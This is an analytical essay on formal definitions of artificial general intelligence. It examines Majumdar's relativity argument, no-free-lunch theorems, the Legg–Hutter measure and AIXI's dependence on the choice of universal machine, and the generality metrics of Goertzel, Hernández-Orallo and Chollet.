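# Formal definitions of artificial general intelligence, and what they can support about existence, robustness and self-verification

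## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work humans can do, rather than a single job such as playing chess. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper to describe systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg independently came up with the same phrase in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book.

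People still disagree about what it means to call a system AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, written that same month, notes that AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions and is still missing by others. Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who dates AGI to the first large language models because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, a researcher also cited there, holds that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet first. The two could agree about what any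 model can do, since they differ in the conditions they set.

Can "this system is generally intelligent" be a precise statement, either definitely true or definitely false? If so, people would like it to support three further claims. Existence is the claim that at least one system satisfies the definition. Robustness is the claim that a system which satisfies the definition still does so when the tasks change. Self-verification is the claim that the system can establish, by its own reasoning, that it is reliable or general. One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. A cook may be excellent with a restaurant's present menu but hopeless once the owner changes it, and a cook who could cope with any menu may be unable to prove it in advance.

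*The Relativity of AGI*, a January 2026 preprint by Angshul Majumdar, examines all three claims and rejects each in its absolute form. The paper usefully defines its terms before it argues, and those terms, or close variants of them, are common in the theory of learning machines.

### The terms

Most of the vocabulary translates into a restaurant kitchen. The last two terms come from the theory of computation and need other examples.

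| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent (A) | A system that maps what it has observed and done so far to its next action | The cook, who looks at the pans and the orders and decides what to do next |
| Environment (e) | What the agent interacts with | The stove, the ingredients, the waiters and their orders |
| Task (τ) | An environment together with a rule for scoring what happens in it | A Friday dinner service, with the share of plates that go out within twenty minutes as the rule |
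| Task family | The set of tasks under consideration | Every kind of service the restaurant offers |
| Task distribution (μ) | A probability for each task in the family, which says how much that task counts | Six services in ten are quiet lunches, three are busy dinners, one is a wedding |
| Score | The agent's expected result on a task, on a scale from 0 to 1 | The share of plates on time that the cook averages over many such Fridays |
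| Budget (B) | The limits on computation, memory, data, time and tool calls | One stove, one assistant, no phone calls to a better cook |
| Index of a claim | The task family, task distribution, scoring rule and budget to which the claim refers | What "a good cook" leaves out and "punctual at this restaurant's usual mix of services, with one stove" puts in |
| Computable | Obtainable by a program that always finishes with the right answer | The total of a bill |
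| Undecidable | Said of a yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases that no single program answers correctly in every case | Whether a program, still running behind its progress bar, will ever finish |

A task includes its scoring rule, so running a kitchen with a prize for low waste is a different task from running the same kitchen with a prize for speed. A problem is "undecidable" if no single method gives the right answer in every case, even if many cases are easy. One example is determining whether a program will finish. The answer is obvious for a program that prints one word and stops. If a program finishes, running it long enough will show that, but no amount of waiting shows that a program will run forever, and mathematicians have proved that no other method works for all programs either.

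The budget and the other conditions under which a test runs can change the result. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments whose rules the agent has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, each from a different harness (the software that connects a model to the test). Astra scored 62.7% in a standard harness, where it carries forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% in a harness that preserves its reasoning state between requests. The higher score also cost less, at $19,000 against $26,000. Astra therefore has no single score on ARC-AGI-3 unless the harness is specified. Bach's complaint about devouring the internet is also about the budget, in his case for data.

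### Why the task distribution matters

Write Π(τ, A; B) for the score of agent A on task τ under budget B. With a finite family of tasks, the agent's average score under the distribution μ is

G_μ(A; B) = Σ μ(τ) · Π(τ, A; B),

where the sum runs over all the tasks in the family. Majumdar calls this quantity the generality functional.

Suppose the family has only two tasks, coding and planning. Agent X scores 0.9 on coding and 0.3 on planning. Agent Y scores 0.6 on both. If coding counts for 80 percent, X averages 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 and beats Y's 0.60. If coding counts for 20 percent, X averages 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42 and Y wins. At equal weights they tie. The agents are the same in all three comparisons, so we can't say which is more capable overall without choosing the weights.

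Even with fixed weights, the ranking of two agents can still depend on the measure. Majumdar's second measure is the highest score that an agent reaches on all but a small share δ of the tasks, counted by weight. If coding again has 80 percent of the weight and δ is 10 percent, planning's 20 percent is too large a share to ignore. X's score therefore drops to 0.3 while Y's stays at 0.6, so this measure favours Y, although the average favours X under the same distribution.

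Majumdar turns this dependence into a proposition that once more than one task distribution is admissible, no test of generality that ignores the distribution can agree with the distribution-relative test in every case. He argues that because the average score changes with the distribution, the verdict "general" or "not general" must change too, but a score can change without crossing the pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.7, raising the weight on coding from 70 to 90 percent raises X's average from 0.72 to 0.84, and X passes throughout. With a pass mark of 0.5, Y passes whatever the weights. The proposition therefore needs the extra condition that some agent's score crosses the pass mark between two admissible distributions. X's score crosses 0.7 between the weightings of 20 and 80 percent, so the condition is easy to meet and the basic point stands. But the distribution matters more for agents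 with uneven abilities, and it doesn't matter for an agent that reaches the pass mark on every task on the list.

### Three one-sentence definitions

Majumdar rejects three popular definitions before giving his own. He says that none of them defines a coherent property, and that no advance in engineering could fix them.

He complains that nobody has said which humans "human-level intelligence" refers to. People differ in ability, culture, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks, way of adding up abilities, or budget. All of this is true, but the remedy is to choose. Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group, propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who attempt the same tasks as the machine with the same instructions, response format and tools. A system's result in each of ten mental faculties is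 the percentage of that sample it outperforms. They leave open how to combine several tasks into one score per faculty, so a further choice remains. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, pick a "well-educated adult" and give each of ten cognitive domains a weight of 10 percent. The scale of Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises, starts lower, with an unskilled human. A system could pass one of these tests and fail another, but whether it passes a given test is a question with an answer. The vagueness of "human" shows that a specification is missing, not that the idea is incoherent.

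Majumdar also objects to "human-level", whatever the baseline, on the grounds that humans are not general. They have adapted to a narrow range of surroundings, and they fail at large-scale arithmetic that any computer can do easily. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) raises the same objection to the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. Fast Company (2025) quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that people are general only over the problems they can imagine, and that there are many they cannot. His critics reply in the same article that a person can be a generalist without being best at every task, especially when compared with a calculator.

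This objection seems to prove less than Majumdar wants. It shows that matching humans is not the same as succeeding at everything. But the claim that humans are not general in an absolute sense requires a standard of generality that holds for any set of tasks, and his main thesis is that no such standard exists. On a relative definition like his, a person might well count as general for the tasks of ordinary adult life.

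Majumdar poses a dilemma for the idea of a system that "can solve any problem". If the class of problems is unrestricted, it includes undecidable questions, such as whether an arbitrary program will finish, and no program can succeed at all of them. If the class is restricted enough to make success possible, "universal problem solver" just means competence within a domain.

The first half is sound, but it supports a different charge from the one he makes. A definition that nothing can satisfy is still coherent ("the largest whole number" is an example), and the statement that some system satisfies it is false rather than meaningless. The second half is too harsh, since Majumdar himself goes on to require a restricted and clearly stated family of tasks. Few researchers may ever have held the unrestricted version. Among the published definitions collected in Calderonio's *The Start Button Problem*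 (2025), Legg and Marcus Hutter write of "a wide range of environments" and Goertzel of a variety of goals, tasks and contexts. These phrases are vague, and somebody has to specify how wide the range is, but they do not require anything impossible.

The last of the three is the system that "can learn anything". Here Majumdar appeals to the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible pattern in the data counts the same. A learner that does better on some patterns must do worse on others, so anyone who claims general learning is always assuming, explicitly or not, that some tasks matter more.

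How much this rules out depends on what "anything" means. The Decoder reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In the same reply, he conceded that any finite, practical system has to specialise to some degree around the tasks it is learning. The two statements are compatible because the first allows unlimited resources and the second assumes finite ones. The first statement specifies both a task family (computable patterns) and a resource budget (unlimited). It therefore differs from a claim of equal success on every pattern under a fixed budget, and the theorem does not directly apply to it. One can still dispute whether it is true of brains or present AI systems, and whether a claim about unlimited resources is of much practical use.

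### "False" and "undefined"

Majumdar states four main results:

1. Generality is relative: there is no notion of AGI that is independent of the task distribution.
2. Arbitrarily small changes to the task distribution can destroy the property, by giving more weight to tasks on which the agent fails.
3. Transfer from one set of tasks to another has limits when resources are finite.
4. No computable procedure, including one that the agent runs on itself, can correctly decide for every agent whether it is an AGI, a result he draws from Rice's theorem about the behaviour of programs.

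From these he concludes that strong claims of AGI made without an index are "not false but undefined". Similarly, "The museum is ten minutes away" is neither true nor false until someone says from where and by what means of transport, so denying it is as much a mistake as asserting it. Huang's "AGI has arrived", as it stands, has the same problem. Majumdar also calls predicted dates for AGI category errors when they come without a task distribution and a way of scoring. This criticism does not apply to a forecast that names a test and a pass mark.

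Such a sentence can also be completed by covering every case instead of naming one. "The museum is ten minutes on foot from every station in the city" is complete, though probably false. Similarly, "This agent averages at least 0.5 under every weighting of coding and planning" is true of Y and false of X, whose average falls to 0.3 when all the weight is on planning. Majumdar himself proves that, for a finite family of tasks, an agent's worst average over all possible distributions equals its lowest score on any single task. He also grants that a demand for success on every task is "formally well-defined". He sets it aside because for rich families of tasks such a guarantee is either unattainable or vacuous, and because adding one task chosen to defeat the agent can lower the minimum. These are good reasons to expect the claim to be false or not worth making, but it is still well defined.

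The word "undefined" therefore applies only when a speaker omits the index and the context does not supply it, which the speaker can fix in a sentence. Only the first of the four results supports calling the claim undefined. The other three concern agents, distributions and certifiers for which the index is already specified, so they cannot show that the claim lacks a meaning. If they hold, they limit what a meaningful claim of general intelligence can support.

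## Weighting all possible tasks at once

A claim of generality can cover all possible tasks instead of a chosen few, but it still needs a task distribution to combine the scores. Two distributions can be defined without knowing what the tasks are about. One gives every task the same weight, and the other gives more weight to tasks with short descriptions.

### Equal weight

The no-free-lunch theorems show that all learners perform equally well on average over all possible tasks. David Wolpert proved this in 1996 for learning from examples. In 1997 he and William Macready proved a counterpart for search methods, which look for the best point in an unknown landscape by trying one point at a time.

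An example with three inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, shows why. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to answer all three, and each way is a function that a learner might face. Suppose the learner sees the answers to inputs 1 and 2 and has to guess the answer to input 3. One rule is to repeat the answer to input 2, and the opposite rule is to reverse it.

| Answers to inputs 1 and 2 | Answer to input 3 | "Repeat" | "Reverse" |
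|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes, yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes, no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes, no | no | right | wrong |
| no, yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no, yes | no | wrong | right |
| no, no | yes | wrong | right |
| no, no | no | right | wrong |

A rule for guessing the third answer makes one guess for each of the four possible pairs of first and second answers, so there are 16 rules. Each of them is right for four of the eight functions. Exactly two functions fit each pair, and they disagree about the third answer, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other.

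Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give the general formula in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. If there are n possible labels and every function has equal weight, any learner mislabels on average (n − 1)/n of the inputs it has not seen, the same error rate as blind guessing. That rate is half for two labels and nine tenths for ten.

A prediction rule's good and bad records also balance out across all possible histories. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, based on previous mornings. Over three mornings there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one.

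Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, including perverse ones. Cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods, holds back part of the data and picks the method that predicts that part best, while anti-cross-validation picks the method that predicts it worst. On Wolpert's reading, neither has a better formal justification.

For predictions that are simply right or wrong, the equal-weight average defines general ability precisely but is useless, because every agent gets the same score. Whether the theorems are also discouraging for real learners is a separate question, and most of the debate has been about the weights. Lattimore and Hutter point out that if every possible sequence of colours has equal weight, the sky is as likely to be green as blue tomorrow, even after a thousand years of blue. Under such weights, nobody can learn anything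 from data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald endorse the complaint, which goes back to the 1990s, that the theorems describe a universe in which learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that all learners are equally good there.

Wolpert agreed that uneven weights explain why some algorithms do better in practice, but he replied that nobody can justify particular uneven weights without appealing to experience. He argued that a change of weights could favour either of two algorithms, and that they perform equally well when averaged over all possible weightings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this average gives all *weightings* equal weight, which also needs a justification. I think they are right that the burden of justification falls on whoever asserts the equivalence. But they don't supply better weights, and they doubt that a probability for each possible learning situation means much.

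Wolpert's later account, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), expresses the dependence on weights as a formula. A learner's performance is an inner product of two lists of numbers, each with one entry for every possible function. One list describes the learner and the other describes the world, and the better they match, the better the learner performs. Uneven weights do not guarantee a match, since Lattimore and Hutter mention uneven distributions, with certain symmetries, under which all learners still perform equally well.

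A weaker result holds without any weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that for any rule that goes straight from data to conclusions, there is a situation in which it fails and some other rule succeeds. For example, "repeat" fails on yes, yes, no, where "reverse" succeeds. So no single rule of this kind can learn everything that some rule can learn. They add that many standard methods take a set of candidate patterns from the user as well as data. Learning theory can show that such a method does about as well as possible relative to those candidates, but the user has already made a guess about the task by supplying them.

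This result establishes a trade-off between success in one place and success elsewhere only for the equal-weight average. Majumdar goes further when he appeals to no free lunch to say that the trade-off always holds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report results by Gordon Belot on predicting endless sequences, where for every computable learner there is another that succeeds wherever the first does and in further cases too, so some learners are better than others but none is best.

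The data that people want to learn from also seems to have structure that most possible data lacks. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) compressed a large set of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes, including the program that unpacks it. If all texts as long as the original were equally likely, the chance of getting one that compresses so well would be below 1 in 10 to the power of 1,292,913,987. After shuffling the data, they could compress it only to 836.7 megabytes, so much of the saving came from the order of the text. They also rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into small pictures and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still fitted the correct labels more readily than random labels.

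People tend to collect data in which they expect to find a pattern, so these datasets are not a fair sample of all possible tasks. They still show that equal weight is badly wrong for the tasks people care about, but not which uneven weights are right. Goldblum and colleagues suggest a direction by observing that real data and neural networks both tend towards simplicity.

### Weighting by simplicity

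In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define a measure of intelligence that gives simpler environments more weight. They could not have used equal weights because their measure covers infinitely many environments. The total would be infinite if the weights were positive and zero if they were all zero.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols. A string of a million ones has a short program, but a record of a million coin tosses almost always needs a program of about a million bits, since the program has to contain the tosses.

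An environment also has a K if a program can compute how it responds to the agent. In Legg and Hutter's example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins each round, and the player guesses the number of heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, a guess of one head wins half the time, and a guess of zero or two wins a quarter of the time. A short program can compute those probabilities. If the bias of the coins changed from round to round according to an elaborate schedule, the program would have to be longer.

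The Legg–Hutter measure of an agent A is

Υ(A) = Σ 2^(−K(e)) · V(e, A),

where the sum runs over all computable environments e, and V(e, A) is the total reward that A can expect in e, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. The weights add up to at most 1 because the machine accepts only programs of which none is the beginning of another. The programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition, for example, and their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Apart from the fact that the total can fall short of 1, this is Majumdar's average score with a particular task distribution filled in. It leaves out the budget, since Legg and Hutter let the agent be any function at all, however long it would take to compute.

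Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives these four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. On intelligence tests, 10 is the correct answer, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the simpler answer too, on average.

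The sensible choice can still lose, as another of their examples shows. A man points to a series of ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?", handing over the note each time the player says yes. In the thirteenth round he shoots anyone who says yes. A clever player who has noticed the pattern says yes and dies, while a dim one who hasn't might survive. The measure should still give the clever player a higher score, and it does, because a game with a special rule for round thirteen takes a longer program than the same game without it, and so gets less weight.

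*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The justification is indeed incomplete, because even if simpler hypotheses deserve more credence, it does not follow that one extra bit should reduce the weight by exactly half, rather than by a third or three quarters.

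Simplicity weights do make some learners better than others on average. Lattimore and Hutter show that under such weights some learner gets an average error below one half, in a setting where it has already seen all but a fixed number of the labels. They call this proposition "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny. To do much better, a learner also needs informative examples. Suppose each of the sixteen strings of four binary digits has its first digit as its label. A learner that has seen only the eight strings beginning with 0 will find that the simplest pattern is "always 0", and it will get the other eight wrong. If coin tosses decide which strings it sees, it will probably find the right pattern.

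The agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score is AIXI, which Hutter first described in 2000 and which no computer can run exactly. AIXI uses the weights as its initial beliefs about which environment it is in. After each observation, it shifts belief towards the environments that made that observation likely, then takes the action with the highest expected reward over the rest of its life. No agent can score higher, because the score is the expected reward when the environment is drawn at random with those weights, and AIXI is defined to maximize that expected reward.

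### Changing the machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in or, in the theory's terms, the universal machine that runs it. Suppose a maze has a program of 2 bits on one machine and 10 bits on another, while a market has a program of 10 bits on the first machine and 2 bits on the second. Of two specialists, one earns the full reward in the maze and the other in the market, and neither earns anything elsewhere.

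| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest program for the maze | 2 bits | 10 bits |
| Shortest program for the market | 10 bits | 2 bits |
| Score of the maze specialist | 1/4 | 1/1024 |
| Score of the market specialist | 1/1024 | 1/4 |

The maze specialist is 256 times as intelligent as the market specialist on machine 1, and the ratio is reversed on machine 2, although neither agent has changed.

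The example is consistent with the invariance theorem, by which any two universal machines have a constant c such that the K of any string differs by at most c bits between them. This holds because one machine can run the other's programs through a translator, and c is the translator's length. In the example, c is 8. Because K is in the exponent of the weight, a difference of 8 bits in K changes the weight by a factor of 2⁸ = 256. A translator of 100 bits would allow a factor of about 10³⁰.

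The constant matters little for other purposes, such as compressing a file of a billion bits, where a hundred bits hardly make a difference. It matters more in the Legg–Hutter sum because the shortest programs carry the most weight, and a fixed number of bits affects them most.

K limits the number of errors made by Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that uses the same kind of weights, so a bad choice of machine adds only a limited number of errors. The method receives the right answer after every guess, whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it took and may never get the chance to try the others.

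Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, examine how bad the choice of weights can be. Their measure is the same as Legg and Hutter's, except that it covers a slightly larger class of environments and discounts later rewards. They rely on a basic result: for any environment in the class, some universal machine gives that environment nearly all the weight and divides the rest as before.

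In some environments, the agent's first action leads either to a reward of 1 forever or to a reward of 0 forever. If one such environment has 99.9 percent of the weight, every deterministic agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. If AIXI is built for one machine, we can choose a second machine that gives this much weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to 0 forever. On the second machine, AIXI scores almost 0, while agents that start with a different action score almost 1. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it comes as close as you like to the highest possible score.

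A bad choice of machine can also make AIXI behave badly. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" around an arbitrary computable policy, such as always turning left. This prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent turns left, but gives no further reward once it turns right. As long as AIXI turns left, it sees no evidence against this belief.

Suppose AIXI assigns a total probability of 1/11 to all environments other than the punishing one. It then expects at most 1/11 of the full reward, about 0.09, from turning right. If it expects more than 0.1 from turning left, it will keep turning left, even if turning right is much better. An AIXI with such beliefs can score close to the lowest possible value on an ordinary machine.

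For an agent with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter find a machine on which every policy is optimal. It scrambles the agent's actions with random bits, so the choice of action doesn't affect the agent's expected reward. On this machine, weighting tasks by simplicity leaves all policies tied, just as weighting them equally did.

Machines like these look contrived, and the obvious remedy would be to require a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another. In his scheme, one machine simulates another with a probability that depends on how short the translating program is. Each machine's weight would have been its share in the stable pattern the process settled into, but Müller found that no stable pattern exists.

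Another idea is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some reference machine. Leike and Hutter object that somebody then has to choose the reference machine. The restriction would also still allow some bad machines. They calculate that the translator from the reference machine to a dogmatic one can be as short as 10 bits when the dogmatic environment leaves AIXI a tolerance of one in a thousand. The translator in the other direction grows with the length of the policy, so it can also be short for a policy like "do nothing".

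A third suggestion, from Legg and Joel Veness in 2013, is to use symmetric weights, under which an agent that acts at random scores exactly one half. If this means that each environment has the same weight as a copy with inverted rewards, an agent that ignores its rewards also averages one half, because it behaves identically in both copies. "Do nothing" can then no longer score near the top. But symmetry does not determine how much weight each pair gets relative to other pairs, so the maze and market specialists could still swap places in the ranking.

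Lattimore and Hutter expect the quirks of particular machines to matter less in larger problems, as long as the machines are "natural", but nobody has managed to define that word. Until someone does, the Legg–Hutter measure gives a definite result only once a machine is chosen, and choosing a machine amounts to choosing a task distribution. Leike and Hutter themselves conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

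### Doing without weights

Economists use Pareto optimality to compare outcomes without weighing one person's interests against another's. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI has this property, which at first seems to set it apart from other agents regardless of the weights.

Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, however foolish, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. If a rival policy did, the two would have to act differently at some point. One can then construct an environment that reproduces everything up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the original policy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The original policy does better than the rival there,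 which contradicts the assumption.

One can also require a good average score under every possible distribution over tasks. For a finite family of tasks, this is equivalent to requiring a good score on every task, by Majumdar's Theorem 6.4 on worst averages. This is because a weighted average can't be lower than the lowest score in it, and a distribution that puts all its weight on the agent's worst task makes the average equal to that score.

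Majumdar calls this theorem "No Distribution-Independent AGI" and infers that no threshold on expected performance can define AGI uniformly over all distributions. The theorem shows nearly the opposite, since "scores at least 0.5 on every task in the family" is such a definition, and agent Y satisfies it with 0.6 on both coding and planning. He adds that impossibility for a finite family would carry over to any larger family that contains it. That is true, but he has not shown impossibility for the finite family.

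His conclusion is better supported when the family contains all computable environments, though not because of the theorem. One computable environment gives no reward whatever the agent does, so every agent's worst score is 0. Comparing each agent with the best possible agent for each environment would avoid this problem, but it creates another. Suppose a lock opens only after the right sequence of 20 presses on two buttons and allows a single attempt. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 such locks, each trivial for an agent that has the code built in. Any one agent's chances of opening the various locks add up to 1, so for some lock its chance is less than one in a million, and longer codes make that chance as small as you like. Without weights, requiring success in every environment therefore either gives all agents the same score or sets a standard that none can come close to meeting.

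### Whether "general" means "universal"

The public dispute between LeCun and Hassabis, which began in December 2025, depends on the same choices. LeCun denied that humans are general, and Hassabis objected that he had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. LeCun and three co-authors replied in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They follow Legg and Hutter in defining universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments. They say humans lack both this and the ability to learn anything computable, which is how they interpret Hassabis's use of "general".

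Their main argument is that there are so many possible functions that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of them. They consider it irrelevant whether a brain could in principle run any program.

The fraction is tiny, but counting gives every function equal weight, and almost all functions are as patternless as a record of coin tosses. A general bound that Goldblum and colleagues cite implies that at most about one function in 500,000 has a description even 20 bits shorter than the plain list of its values. No learner beats chance on average on the unseen part of a patternless function, so failing to predict such functions doesn't make humans less general than any other learner.

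LeCun and his co-authors also use no free lunch against Legg and Hutter. They argue that an agent that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost nothing left for each, so a definition that covers everything computable is not feasible. This would be a good objection to a definition that required equal success everywhere, but the Legg–Hutter measure does not require this. Its weights have a finite sum, so some finite number of environments carries 99 percent of the total, and an agent can concentrate on those. The measure's dependence on the choice of machine is a much more serious problem.

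Their chess example does not rely on counting, because chess has short rules and plenty of structure and would matter under almost any sensible weighting. People are weak at it, since a program that easily beats Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, isn't hard to write. Hassabis could reply that a person with a pencil, enough paper and unlimited time could carry out the program's steps by hand. LeCun could answer that nobody could do so during a game. Both would be right, because they assume different limits on time and paper.

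LeCun and his co-authors propose replacing generality as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also do tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. This definition still depends on a task distribution, because somebody has to decide which tasks are important, and neither counting functions nor measuring programs will settle that.

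## Definitions that name their tasks

Several definitions of general intelligence let the user choose the tasks and turn that choice into a score. Each also requires another input, such as a scale of difficulty or a rule for combining strengths and weaknesses.

### Goals and environments

Ben Goertzel wanted a measure closer to real minds, which combine some universality with specialisation for particular environments and goals. His *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) builds on the Legg–Hutter measure but lets the definer choose two distributions, one over environments and one over goals. An agent's "pragmatic general intelligence" is its expected success when we draw an environment and a goal from these distributions.

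Suppose a household robot spends 70 percent of its time in the kitchen and 30 percent in the garden. Half of its kitchen jobs are cooking and half are cleaning, and in the garden it only weeds. If it scores 0.4 at cooking, 0.8 at cleaning and 0.9 at weeding, its total is 0.7 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69. The two distributions together make up a task distribution, so this is the same kind of average as Majumdar's. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) returns to the idea and treats reward of this kind as only the goal-achieving aspect of intelligence.

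Goertzel's "efficient pragmatic general intelligence" also takes account of the computation an agent uses. If we divide score by computation, a robot that scores 0.69 with three units gets 0.23, and one that scores 0.40 with one unit gets 0.40. But a robot that scores 0.05 with a hundredth of a unit gets 5 and ranks above both, although its score is too low for it to be useful in the kitchen. A ratio therefore needs to be combined with a minimum level of success. If memory and time both count as resources, someone also has to decide how much memory to treat as equivalent to a second of computing time.

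Neither figure shows whether an agent is fairly good everywhere or excellent in a few places, so Goertzel adds a separate "degree of generality" to distinguish general from narrow AI. It measures how widely an agent's competence spreads across contexts, so it depends on how contexts are divided. A robot that can only chop vegetables looks narrow if chopping counts as one context, but much broader if each vegetable counts as a separate context.

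### Difficulty

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, try to avoid this dependence on categories. In their opening example, two agents both average 0.625 over six tasks of four questions each. The first agent looks more general when the results are grouped by task, because it gets some score on every task while the second fails two completely. Sorting the questions by difficulty makes the second look more general, because it does well on easy questions and badly on hard ones. The first has equally mixed results at every level of difficulty, and it gets every question in one subject wrong, including the easy ones.

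They conclude that a general agent is one that solves the whole range of tasks up to some level of difficulty. To measure this, they plot ψ(h), the agent's average success on problems of difficulty h. The area under the curve is the agent's capability:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.

They then calculate M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh, which is larger when more of the successes fall on hard problems. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond has M = Ψ²/2, the lowest possible value for its capability. The "spread" measures the distance from that ideal:

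S = √(2M − Ψ²),

and generality is 1/S. They also rescale generality to run from −1 to +1. For three agents on problems with difficulties from 0 to 10, the formulas give:

| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | infinite | +1 |
| Solves half the problems at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Solves nothing up to 5, everything harder | 5 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

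The agent in the last row gets the same result on all problems of equal difficulty, yet it has the lowest possible generality because it fails the easy ones. An earlier metric, in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), gives it infinite generality, as it does any agent whose results do not vary within any level of difficulty. Both metrics also give infinite generality to an agent that fails everything, because its results have zero spread. Generality is therefore of little use unless we also know the agent's capability. This fits the aim of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, who want to allow for a general assistant that can do only simple things.

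High capability did not always come with high generality when 48 people and 12 computer programs attempted puzzles that ask for the missing letter in a series. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series that fitted the pattern but missed easy ones that did not. In a maze test with 496 participants, capability and generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03).

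This approach needs a measure of difficulty, and the choice of measure can change which system counts as most general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues examined 419 programs that classify iris flowers into three species. They first measured a flower's difficulty by how many of the ten flowers most similar to it belonged to other species, and the most general program was a type of decision tree. When they instead used the number of steps a decision tree needs to classify the flower, the most general program was a support vector machine, a different kind of classifier.

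Even if everyone agreed on which problems are harder, the choice of difficulty scale could change which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent solves everything up to difficulty 4, and another solves half of all problems up to 10. Their capabilities are 4 and 5. If we replace every difficulty by its square root, the order of the problems stays the same, but the capabilities become 2 and about 1.6, so the first agent now scores higher. The definer must also choose a task distribution within each level of difficulty, because ψ(h) is an average over the problems at that level.

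### Learning instead of skill

All these measures can give a high score to an agent that has practised every task for years, or whose designer built in the answers. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) excludes such success by defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The user chooses a scope of tasks, and the measure accounts for what a system knew at the start, how much experience it received, and how far the tasks require it to go beyond that experience. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) simplifies this to the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required.

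If two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten hands and the other after a thousand, the first has learned more efficiently. The comparison changes if the first player already knew a very similar game.

The denominator is hard to measure because it combines experience, such as a thousand hands of cards, with prior knowledge, such as knowledge of a similar game. The hands are easy to count, but the knowledge has to be measured in the same unit. Chollet uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of programs. His definition therefore again depends on the choice of universal machine, and again relies on the length of the shortest program, which no program can compute in every case. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) proposes a "g-index" that a computer can calculate, on the grounds that the variables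 in existing definitions are too difficult to measure.

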